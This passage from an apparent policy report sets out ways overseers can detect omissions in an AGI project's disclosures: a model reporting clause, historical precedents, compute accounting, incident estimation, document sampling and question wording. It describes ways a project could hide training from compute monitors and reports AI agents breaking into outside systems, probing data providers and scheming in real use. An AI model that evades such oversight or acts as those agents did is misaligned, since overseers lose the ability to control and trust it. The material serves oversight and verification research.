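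Arnold and Llerena propose that the duty to report should depend on whether the information would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. That would include anything unexpected, any sign of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and any failure of safety or security measures. This standard is vaguer than a list of harms, so a company may not be sure what it covers. They suggest giving a regulator the power to refine the scope over time and drop kinds of event it already understands.

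### Partner states and the Quebec Agreement

Partner states cannot rely on a national regulator's rules, so they must negotiate what the project will tell them. The closest precedent is the cooperation between the United States and Britain on the atomic bomb.

British scientists were ahead in some of the early research and shared their results. By late 1942 the American programme was much larger, and its leaders saw less need for British help. President Roosevelt approved a policy of restricted interchange in December. Under it, each side would receive information on designing and building weapons only if it could use that information in the current war. Britain was not building full-scale plants, so the rule cut it off from most of what the Americans were learning about them.

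The Americans had reasons for this. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the research, suspected that Britain was interested in the commercial value of atomic energy after the war, and the British side's technical head came from the chemical company ICI. But the American programme also decided what Britain could use. A rule that ties access to purpose lets whoever holds the information leave out almost anything without breaking the agreement.

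Churchill protested for months, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. It promised "full and effective interchange of information and ideas" between scientists in the two countries who were working on the same part of the project. Information about the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared only through case-by-case arrangements that helped finish the project as early as possible, and a joint committee had to approve them. The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. The president would set the terms on which Britain could share in any industrial benefits after the war.

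This let British scientists work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and gave Britain a formal say in decisions. Britain still learned little about the plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington State. Congress ended Britain's access in 1946 by passing the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries. Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it voted, because the two governments had kept it secret from their legislatures.

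Similarly, an AGI project could offer its partners full access to "safety-relevant" information but let the host country decide what is relevant. Partner states should refuse this limit, or at least insist that a committee without a host-country majority decide disputed cases. They should also ask the host country's legislature to approve the agreement, so that a later law doesn't override it by accident.

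### A model clause

The clause below combines the strongest parts of these rules. An overseer's lawyers would have to adapt it to their own legal system.

1. The Project shall report to the Overseer every material fact about the capabilities of its models, its internal use of them, incidents and plans. This includes facts that its staff know and facts that a reasonable search would reveal.
2. A fact is material if a competent official of the Overseer should consider it in doing their job. The Project shall keep a register of the facts that it considered and judged immaterial, with a one-line reason for each. The Overseer may read the register and overrule any entry.
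3. The Project shall use the definitions in the Schedule. It shall state every material fact in the main report, where a competent reader can find and understand it.
4. The Project shall notify the Overseer within 72 hours after any employee learns facts that give reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, or that an earlier report was wrong or incomplete or is now out of date.
5. The Project may withhold details only if it states what kind of information it is withholding, why, and which of the Overseer's staff may inspect it. It may not withhold the existence of a material fact.
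6. If the Project has nothing to report under a heading, it shall say so and describe the search it made.
7. The chief executive and the head of the team that did the work shall each sign that they have made reasonable enquiries and that, to their knowledge, the report omits no material fact.
8. The Overseer shall not penalise an error or omission that the Project reports on time under paragraph 4, before the Overseer has asked about it, unless it was deliberate or reckless.

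**Who judges materiality.** Under paragraph 2, the project first decides which facts are material, but it must apply the North Anna test, which depends on the overseer's job and not on whether the project finds a fact alarming. The result of 78 out of 120 on the hacking tasks would be material even if the project were certain that its safeguards would stop any misuse.

The register lets the overseer see the project's judgements as well as its conclusions. A project may object that the overseer could overrule it to collect trade secrets. A neutral arbiter can reduce that risk by reading a disputed item privately before anyone else sees it. Under a similar procedure in the FRONTIER Act, an official has 30 days to review a disputed redaction in the public version of an assessor's report and may read the unredacted text.

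**The duty to update.** The time limit in paragraph 4 starts when any employee knows, because a company can take weeks to pass news up to the people who decide whether to report it. The paragraph requires reasonable grounds so that one person's hunch does not start the time limit. The duty also covers old reports that were true when the project sent them. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors a comparable duty to file a new report within seven days of deciding that something a developer told the government "is no longer accurate or is materially misleading".

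The FRONTIER Act also has a good model for declaring what is withheld. A developer that redacts a public report must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, keep the redacted information for five years, and send the government the full version. Paragraph 5 adds that the project can't withhold the existence of a material fact, such as the score in the invented hacking case.

A nil return is a signed statement that there is nothing to report under a heading. Requiring one stops the project from omitting a subject by staying silent about it, as Macquarie did. If the project writes "no incidents" when it knows of one, it has made a false statement, which even the narrow law in Thompson's case would cover. The return should also describe how staff searched, because "none" can also mean, as at Davis-Besse, that they were unable to look properly.

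**The personal signature.** Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify that their reports contain no material omission that makes them misleading. Lehman Brothers' executives signed these certificates while the bank was using Repo 105, and the SEC never charged any of them. A signature won't stop an executive determined to mislead, but it can make others ask more questions before signing. The clause also requires the signature of the person who ran the work, because a chief executive can plausibly claim not to have known about an omission. That signature is no guarantee either, since the engineer who carried out the 1996 inspection at Davis-Besse vouched for a misleading description of it.

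**Protection for prompt correction.** Staff who find a mistake in an old report will be tempted to leave it alone if admitting it brings a fine. The EPA waives the punitive part of a penalty for companies that discover a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it, subject to several other conditions. Paragraph 8 applies the same idea. Protection ends once the overseer asks about the subject, because otherwise a project could wait to correct a mistake until someone noticed it. The protection does not cover deliberate or reckless omissions, which will often be hard to prove.

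The clause still does not oblige the project to run any particular test, and a "reasonable search" can only find what is already in its records or known to its staff. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company only has to report the results of its risk assessments, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. The overseer should therefore attach to the clause a list of tests the project must run and the conditions under which it must run them.

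### Would the duty cause over-reporting?

The main objection to a duty like this is that a project that fears punishment will report everything. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected a very low threshold for materiality in company reports to shareholders, partly because managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Bank reporting provides some evidence of this problem. American law punishes a bank for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but a bank risks very little by reporting an innocent one. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and investigators can follow up only a small share of them.

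The objection is strongest against a rule that penalizes omissions but not clutter. Paragraph 3 makes clutter a breach too, because a project that buries an important fact among trivial ones has not put it where a competent reader can find it. If the project is unsure whether to report a fact, it can list it in the register in one line, which the overseer can skip.

The overseer can check the register by sampling it. Suppose the register has 400 entries and the project has misjudged 20 of them. An official who picks 40 at random and reads the records behind them has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the sample contains several mistakes, the official can check more entries. Sampling would probably miss a single badly misjudged entry, so the overseer should also read every entry on the most dangerous abilities.

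Setting deadlines by severity can reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena suggest rapid reports only for the most severe incidents and periodic reports for the rest. If a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the project could send a simple notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would reduce the penalty for finding problems. Overseers should be careful about allowing combined reports, because they can hide a serious incident among minor ones.

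A project may still report too much in the first year, when it does not yet know what the overseer cares about. The overseer can help by telling the project which entries it did not need and changing the Schedule to match. This takes technical staff, and a partner state that can't afford them will struggle with a complete report almost as much as with an incomplete one. Narrowing the duty to whatever the project itself considers significant would save reading time, but it would also let the project decide what its overseers never see.

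## Building an independent list to compare with the report

An overseer can't find what a report leaves out by checking what it contains. Suppose a project reports 60 incidents, and an official picks 20 of them, reads the logs behind each, and finds every description accurate. The official still doesn't know whether there were 60 incidents or 600. Likewise, sampling the model clause's register of immaterial facts tests how well the project judged the facts it listed, but not whether it left any out.

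PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, explains that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. The sample has to come "from a source in which the omitted items are included". To check whether a company has left out sales, an auditor picks shipping documents and looks for each shipment in the sales ledger. To find unrecorded bills, the auditor looks at payments the company made after the year ended and checks whether its year-end accounts included those debts.

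Working back from the ledger to the paperwork instead tests whether the recorded sales really happened. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains both directions in its guidance, but auditors still mix them up. When ACCA reviewed audits, one common fault was testing sales by sampling ledger reports instead of the original documents. Overseers are likely to make the same mistake, because they already have the project's report, while outside records take effort to find.

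### Iraq's missing growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check the declarations. For four years Iraq claimed it had done only a little defensive research on biological weapons, with a staff of ten.

A weapons programme would have needed growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. By 1994 UNSCOM had discovered an Iraqi purchasing body that seemed to supply a possible germ factory. In December UNSCOM wrote to several governments to ask what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. According to a New York Times report relayed by the news agency JTA, Israel supplied copies of documents on the sale of 10 tons of growth media by Oxoid, a British company.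 The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* named Oxoid and a Swiss company, Fluka Chemie, as the suppliers of 39 tons in 1987 and 1988.

UNSCOM compared the imports with Iraq's declared uses in an April 1995 report to the United Nations Security Council. Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, which it said were for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted almost 200 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four or five years. Inspectors found 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq offered several explanations.

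| Iraq's explanation | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|
| The media was for diagnosing hospital patients | It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, but hospitals use packs of up to 1 kg because opened media spoils quickly. The types suited anthrax and botulinum and did not include those that hospitals use most |
| The purchase was a one-off mistake | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990. Its health ministry kept making its usual small purchases throughout |
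| The missing media went to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it along with the paperwork | By Iraq's account, none went to regions without riots. Iraq never resupplied the hospitals, although it had plenty left |
| Documents confirmed some of the deliveries | Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents |

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced agents, but denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing media. In August General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).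 Iraq also declared producing at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

Evidence about the growth media was probably the main reason for Iraq's July admission. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, a chapter of a US Senate report, quotes an intelligence estimate that Iraq admitted the programme only after UNSCOM confronted it with evidence of the purchases. Iraq made a much fuller admission in August, after the general defected. Comparing purchases with declared uses showed that Iraq was hiding something large, but it took the defection to reveal how much of it Iraq had put into weapons.

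The comparison worked because UNSCOM had evidence of the purchases that Iraq did not control. Elsewhere it often had to use Iraq's own figures. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. It inflated the number to hide that it was making its own missile engines. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had substantially misled it during its first four years, when it generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. UNSCOM was still waiting for some governments to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. Unexplained quantities can also mislead the overseer, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

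### The FDA's register of antidepressant trials

UNSCOM had to piece its list together years later, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its list before anyone knows the results. Drug companies must register every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, from this register and looked for each one in the published literature.

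| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Every drug still did better than a placebo, so the literature misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked.

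Someone who checked each published paper against its original data might have noticed the 11 trials with misleading write-ups, but could not have found the 23 unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held these trials back or journals had rejected them. An overseer can use a register to measure how much is missing, but still has to find out why.

### Registering AI tests and training runs in advance

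An AGI project could register its tests and training runs with its overseer in the same way. It should make each entry before it knows the result.

- **For a test:** the model, the version of the test, the number of attempts and the tools allowed, how staff will score it, and when the overseer will get the result.
- **For a training run:** the model it starts from, the chips and hours planned, the expected number of calculations, and the purpose.

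In the invented case of the 120 hacking tasks, the project would have registered both runs. When the report gave only the first run's result of 31 solved tasks, the partner state would have seen that the second run's result was missing. The project would also have found it harder to call the second run "assisted performance" if it had registered that run as a measure of the model's full ability.

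A drug company has a reason to register its trials, because it wants the FDA to count them towards approval. An AGI project may prefer that an alarming test doesn't count, so its staff could run the test privately, see a bad result, and never register it. The overseer can limit this by registering the most important tests itself, each with a due date. It can also require the testing software to log every run automatically, including those that staff consider practice runs.

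Researchers run informal tests all day, and registering each one would waste their time. They could register only tests of dangerous abilities and tests whose results might appear in a report, and let the automatic log cover the rest. Plans also change, so staff should be able to amend an entry as long as the old version remains visible.

An unregistered test is hard to detect from outside because it uses so little computing. Ten attempts at each of 120 tasks might take about 10,000 accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one specialised AI chip running for an hour), while a large project has tens of millions available each month. A large training run uses a noticeable share of that total, so the overseer can look for unregistered runs in the computing records.

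### Checking training runs against computing capacity

Compute accounting means comparing a project's computing capacity with the uses the project reports. Suppose a project has 100,000 accelerators and reports on a 30-day month, or 720 hours.

1. The accelerators could have worked for 100,000 × 720 = 72 million hours.
2. The overseer's meters indicate that they were busy 80% of the time, which makes 57.6 million hours.
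3. The project's reported runs, including those that serve users, add up to 49 million hours.
4. The project has therefore not explained 57.6 − 49 = 8.6 million hours, the equivalent of about 12,000 accelerators working all month.

If each accelerator can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second at its peak, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, and training achieves a third of this, those hours would allow 8.6 million × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ × 10¹⁵, or about 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than that. Until the project explains the hours, the overseer can't rule out that it trained such a model.

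#### Measurement error

A small error in the 80% figure, the share of time the chips were busy, makes a large difference to the gap.

| Share of time busy | Hours used | Hours unexplained | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 49.0m | 0 | none |
| 75% | 54.0m | 5.0m | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% | 57.6m | 8.6m | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 85% | 61.2m | 12.2m | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

If the meters are accurate to within five percentage points, the project has between 5 million and 12 million hours to explain, but if they are accurate only to within twelve points, there may be no gap.

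Declared runs can be as hard to measure as total use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A project might honestly report a run of 10²⁵ calculations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The gap would be as large as a serious training run, even though the project had hidden nothing. But a dishonest project could claim that the calculations from a hidden run were repeats, much as Iraq used its count of destroyed missiles. The overseer can check by rerunning a randomly chosen part of the declared run and measuring how much work it takes.

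One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the project did its declared work efficiently. Waste then counts as unexplained time, which discourages a project from padding its declared runs, but a project with inefficient engineers also has more to explain. The project should list failed runs and restarts separately, with logs, because otherwise it could assign any number of hours to them.

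*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way for overseers to rely less on the project's logs. Secure hardware would issue a receipt for each piece of work, and an operator could combine the receipts to prove that its declared work filled its data centres' capacity, without revealing the work itself. The data centres would need to have this hardware.

#### Training disguised as ordinary use

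The project could make its reported hours match the overseer's total by labeling hidden training as inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. The overseer would therefore need a way to tell training from inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an electricity meter for the whole building could reveal training runs that the operator had declared as inference. In large training runs the chips work in step, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A program that tracks this rhythm detected at least 96% of the misdeclared runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings per second.

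They then tried eight ways to hide the training, and only one worked. Varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, and in small-scale tests the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. The power data came from a simulation, so the method may do worse in a real building, where cooling and other customers also affect the meter, but even a modest meter could make it much more expensive to disguise training.

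#### Splitting the run up

A project could also spread the 8.6 million hours over three months, at 2.9 million a month. A five-point meter error could change the monthly total by 3.6 million hours, so no single month would look suspicious. The overseer should therefore add the months together. The missing hours would total 8.6 million, while independent monthly errors of up to 3.6 million would rarely add up to more than 3.6 × √3, or 6.2 million. Adding months doesn't help if the meter always reads low, so the overseer also needs to calibrate the meter.

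The project could also report all the hours but divide them into 200 "experiments" of 43,000 hours, each too small to attract attention. If each experiment continues training the model produced by the previous one, together they are a single large run. The overseer can detect this from the register because every entry has to name the model it starts from. The overseer can then add up the calculations behind each model.

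The method covers only the data centres the overseer knows about. A project could pass every monthly check and still train a model on chips rented from another company. The method is also poor at detecting improvements that need little computation, such as giving a finished model better tools.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Nobody knows in advance how many incidents there will be, so they have no equivalent of the 72 million hours. An overseer can estimate the total from two incomplete lists using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, catches more later, and estimates the population from the share of the second catch that is marked.

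Suppose a project's report lists 60 incidents over a year. The overseer makes its own list of 40 from affected organisations, journalists and researchers, and 15 incidents appear on both. The project therefore reported 37.5% of the incidents on the overseer's list. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were 160 in total.

This estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version, (61 × 41) ÷ 16 − 1, which gives 155. The standard error is about 25, so the 95% interval is roughly 105 to 205. A method that doesn't assume the error is symmetric gives about 120 to 225. The two lists together contain 85 different incidents, so by this estimate about 70 are on neither list.

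The overseer should start with the 25 incidents that are on its own list but not in the project's report. It can ask about each one without relying on statistics.

The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails for AI incidents, because outsiders and the project both notice the dramatic ones. A project may also report an incident because a journalist has found it. Either problem makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

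The method fails badly when some incidents could never reach the overseer's list. Suppose 120 incidents affected people outside the project. The project listed 45 of them and the overseer listed 40, with 15 on both lists. Another 300 incidents happened entirely inside the project, which listed 15 of them, while the overseer found none. The lists again contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 15 on both, so the estimate is still 155, but the real total is 420. The estimate covers only the kinds of incident that outsiders have some chance of discovering.

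The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the outside list comes from an employee who collected the incidents that management left out, because the two lists will then overlap too little. It also happens if the lists describe one incident so differently that nobody matches the entries. If five more pairs of entries turn out to match, the overlap rises to 20 and the estimate drops to 118.

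Matching the list to the report too loosely makes the report look more complete than it is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings to the US financial regulator, and counted an incident as covered if the filing disclosed that type of risk. As the paper acknowledges, a match doesn't mean the filing described the incident adequately, and comparing the text would have found fewer matches. An overseer should match incidents by date, model and affected system.

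With a third list from a separate source, the overseer can estimate the total from each pair of lists. If the three estimates differ widely, at least two of the lists are probably not independent.

### Known undercounts in 2026

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, collected evidence that the public record of AI agents' misbehaviour in 2026 is incomplete, even for incidents that companies investigated themselves:

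- OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases.
- Anthropic first reported three incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests. A later review found a fourth that its first scan had missed, and its offline monitoring doesn't cover all internal use.
- After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an automated scan by Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that it later recovered by reproducing the attackers' decoding method.
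- The earliest known activity by AI agents probing outside data providers dated from May until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found cases from March and possibly from November 2025.

If the 20% of samples that OpenAI monitored were chosen at random and the monitor caught every case in them, the true number of cases would be about five times the number found. For example, if the monitor found 12 cases, there would be about 60 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 105. A real monitor misses some cases, so the total would probably be higher. This estimate doesn't work if staff chose the samples because they looked suspicious.

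Public lists also have gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the filters that an incident has to pass before it enters a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. A shocking chatbot answer in English that spreads on social media will probably pass all of these filters. Incidents that a government suppresses for national security reasons may not, and these could matter most to a partner state.

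A list built by searching social media directly would still be incomplete. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming in real use. It concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested, partly because professional developers often can't share transcripts. Nobody can tell how much higher without the monitoring data that AI companies hold.

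Trends in public lists are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that incident counts rise when AI gets more media attention, and that routine incidents may get less coverage as people become used to AI. A project's public incident count could therefore halve because the project became safer or because journalists covered fewer of its incidents.

### Sampling the files that the project kept back

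When an overseer asks for documents, it can check whether the project handed over everything relevant by sampling the documents that weren't handed over. Lawyers call this an elusion test and use it in lawsuits where one side has to search a huge collection of files for documents the other side requested.

Suppose a partner state asks for every file about agents that tried to get around their controls. The project searches its records, hands over 12,000 files and withholds a million that it considers irrelevant. The partner state's officials read a random sample of 1,500 withheld files and find six that the project should have handed over. That rate of 0.4% suggests that about 4,000 relevant files remain among the million, with a 95% interval of about 1,500 to 8,700. The project has handed over roughly 75% of the relevant files, but the true share could be from 58% to 89%.

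Officials should also consider what the six files contain. Six copies of a lunch invitation that mentions the monitoring team are less worrying than one email asking staff not to write something down. If all six files came from the same team, officials should sample that team's files next.

If none of the 1,500 files were relevant, the million could still include up to about 2,000 relevant ones, by the usual 95% standard, so finding nothing would not prove that the project had handed over everything. The test would have only a 0.15% chance of picking a single important document, so, like random reading of the 12,000-page file, it can't rule one out.

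A project can also make the test less sensitive by adding irrelevant files. If it adds nine million automatic system messages to the collection, the 4,000 relevant files are spread among ten million. A sample of 1,500 would have about a 55% chance of containing no relevant files. The officials should remove such messages before sampling, or sample emails, test logs and meeting notes separately.

The project should explain bland labels such as "configuration C" before the test begins, so that officials can recognise the relevant files. If the project won't let officials read the files because they contain trade secrets, the neutral arbiter who settles disputes about the register can read the sample instead.

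The auditors' rule applies here too, because the sample can include only files that still exist and that the project has put in the collection. It will miss messages on personal phones and conversations that nobody wrote down. Files can also disappear without any intent to hide them. From May 2026 OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the board was erased when OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage on 4 July. Unless copies survived elsewhere, no sample taken after the rebuild could include the erased messages.

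To find gaps like this, officials can ask for a monthly count of the files on each system, taken from backups or storage bills, and compare it with the collection. If a team that usually creates 3,000 files a month has only 200 for July, they should ask what happened to the rest before they draw the sample. If the missing records can't be recovered, PCAOB's standard suggests that officials should consider whether their conclusion would change if those records were unfavourable and, if it would, look for other evidence.

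## Asking questions that a literally true answer cannot evade

When cross-checks reveal that something is missing from a report, the overseer has to ask the project about it. If the question is loosely worded, the project can give a true answer that still hides the missing information. The US Supreme Court considered such an answer in a case about a film producer's bank accounts.

### Samuel Bronston's Swiss accounts

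Samuel Bronston's company made films in Europe and had 37 foreign bank accounts in 1962. In 1964 the company asked a court for an arrangement with its creditors. At a hearing two years later, a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about the company's assets.

The lawyer asked, "Do you have any bank accounts in Swiss banks, Mr. Bronston?" Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer then asked about accounts held by nominees.

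Bronston's answers were all true, but when the lawyer asked about him, he answered about the company. He had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until June 1964, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 1973. The statute punishes a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", and Bronston believed everything he had said. Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably take the reply as a denial, but he held that the statute did not cover what a true answer merely implies. One more question would have exposed the evasion, and it was the questioner's job to "pin the witness down to the specific object of the questioner's inquiry".

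Burger's main reason was that honest witnesses under pressure also give answers that miss the question. If juries could convict them for an implication, people might be afraid to testify. He acknowledged the argument that listeners assume an odd answer must be relevant and so hear a denial in it, but replied that a questioner who notices the mismatch should press on. That doesn't help a questioner who fails to notice, as seems to have happened in this case.

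The opinion also shows that questions asking for a number are hard to evade. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a shop 50 times but, when asked how many times, said five. Burger doubted that such an answer was even "technically true". A project that understates a number therefore takes a much bigger legal risk than one that changes the subject.

### Rules for wording a question

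An overseer can avoid the creditor's mistake by following five rules:

1. Define the terms, starting with "you". In *United States v. Bronston*, the ruling that the Supreme Court reversed, the appeal judges discussed whether "you" was singular or plural. For an AGI project it should cover subsidiaries, contractors and anyone else who runs the project's models.
2. Give a start date and an end date. "Do you have" covered only the day of the hearing. The start date should be early enough to include the events that matter, unlike the NRC's four-year period at Davis-Besse, which just missed the 1996 inspection.
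3. Cover every model, including unreleased versions, modified copies and models that only staff use.
4. Ask for a complete list and its total, or a nil return.
5. Compare the answer with the question before moving on. If the project has changed the person, period, model or unit of measurement, ask again in the same words.

Under these rules, the lawyer would have asked Bronston to list every Swiss account that he, or any company he controlled, had held since 1955, with the dates and largest balance of each. Bronston would have had to disclose his Geneva account, refuse to answer, or lie.

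The fifth rule is easier to apply in writing. The overseer can send a form with a separate box for each part of the question, so that an unanswered part leaves an empty box. In a meeting, an official can state the implied denial and ask the project to confirm it, as in "So you personally have never had a Swiss account?"

The more precisely an overseer words a question, the more easily a project can argue that everything else was outside it. Burger noted that the law on fraud is stricter about misleading selections of true facts, because a fraudster chooses what to present, whereas the questioning lawyer largely controls what a witness discloses. An overseer that relies on questions alone takes on the lawyer's responsibility for anything it forgets to ask. Each set of questions should therefore state that it does not limit the project's duty of completeness, and end with an open question,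 such as "What else would a competent official want to know about this?"

### Three weak questions, rewritten

**"Have your models caused any serious security incidents this year?"** A project whose agents broke into another company's system during a test could reply, "No customer has reported a serious incident." A better version is:

> List every occasion from 1 January 2026 to the date of your answer on which any model you trained, released or not, entered a computer system without its owner's permission. Include tests and cases you are still investigating. For each, give the model, the date, and the date an employee first knew. State the total. If there were none, write "none" and list the logs you searched.

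Removing "serious" and "incident" stops the project from relying on its own definitions of those words. Naming tests and open investigations stops it from leaving out an event because it happened in a test or is still being investigated, and "any model you trained" prevents it from answering only about products. The project could still fail to report a break-in that nobody has noticed, but its description of how it searched would show how likely that is.

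**"Is your latest model capable of autonomous hacking?"** In the invented case of the 120 hacking tasks, the project could answer, "It falls well below our threshold for autonomous capability." This is true under its own narrow definition. The partner state could ask instead:

> For each model that existed on 30 September 2026, list every run of the 120 hacking tasks, including partial and practice runs. Give the number of tasks solved, the attempts allowed and the tools provided. Mark the highest score.

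The project would have to report the 78 solved tasks along with the 31. It could no longer use "latest" to mean the latest model on sale, or call the second run "assisted performance" and leave it out. It might still not have tested its strongest model, but that model would then appear in the list with no runs beside it.

**"Do you plan to train a more powerful model?"** The project could say, "We have made no decision about a successor," while its engineers reserve the chips. The partner state could ask:

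> List every training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations that you have started, budgeted for or reserved computing capacity for. Count runs that continue from one another as a single run. For each, give the start date, the number of chips and who approved the spending. Include runs that management has discussed in writing but not approved.

Budgets and reservations exist before a formal decision, so the project can't evade a question about them by saying it has made no decision. Adding linked runs together stops the project from hiding one large run by dividing it into small experiments. The question won't uncover a plan that executives have discussed only aloud, which is one reason to interview staff as well.

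### Control questions

A control question is one whose answer the overseer already knows. The overseer mixes a few of these with ordinary questions and uses the replies to judge how far to trust the other answers. UNSCOM could test Iraq's explanations for its growth media in a similar way.

The best control questions are about facts that are awkward for the project and that it doesn't know the overseer has. If a company has told a regulator that one of the project's agents probed its network on 4 May, the regulator could ask the project to list all such events in May. The regulator shouldn't mention the company or the date, because the project would then know exactly what it had to admit.

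Several control questions are much better than one. Suppose a project evades each question about awkward facts independently, with a one in five chance. Five control questions then have a 67% chance of catching at least one evasion, and ten have an 89% chance. If the project answers all ten fully, its true rate of evasion could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Even that figure may be too optimistic. An overseer mostly knows facts that are already known outside the project, and the project may guess this and be candid about them. Its answers about purely internal matters could be much less candid. A control question can also put a source at risk, since asking about something only one employee knew could expose that employee.

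### Interviewing staff separately

In several of the earlier cases, including Davis-Besse, the people who did the work knew more than those who spoke to outsiders. An overseer can find such differences by asking people at different levels the same question, separately and on the same day, before they can compare answers.

Suppose a regulator asks four people how long the project's newest model can work without human help.

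| Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the tests | Nine days, in a test that ended last week |
| Team leader | Five days, in the last test the team has written up |
| Head of safety | Two days, the longest period the safety team has approved |
| Chief executive | Eight hours, in the version customers use |

All four may be honest. The engineer is describing the newest model, the team leader is describing the newest written result, the head of safety is describing what is permitted, and the chief executive is describing a product. A report that management approved would probably have given one of the lower figures. The regulator now knows to ask for the nine-day test, and can see that either few people had heard about it or senior staff had understood the question differently.

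The overseer should choose interviewees from a full staff list and start with the most junior, so that it can later question their managers about specific facts. Useful closing questions are "Who else worked on this?" and "What did you expect to see in the report that isn't there?"

If every interviewee uses the same unusual phrase, management may have coached them, or they may have read the same briefing. People will speak less freely if a manager or the project's lawyer is in the room, so interviewees should be able to come alone or bring their own lawyer. They should also have a few days to correct their answers, because Burger's point about nervous witnesses applies to engineers too, and a badly phrased answer about a complicated system is often an honest mistake.

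### What silence should mean

Sometimes the project gives no answer at all. According to economists' unravelling argument, an overseer should then assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved it in 1981, according to *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025). In theory, the same reasoning should stop senders from hiding bad news in complex reports.

Suppose 24 projects have each run a hacking test. Four scored 0%, four scored 20%, and so on up to four that scored 100%. Each project may report its score or say nothing, but it may not lie, and it wants the overseer to think its model is harmless.

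The overseer first assumes that a silent project has an average score, 50%, so the projects that scored less than that report. This raises the average of the silent projects to 80%, so the projects with 60% report. The average then rises to 90%, so those with 80% report. Only the projects with 100% are still silent, so the overseer can treat silence as a score of 100%.

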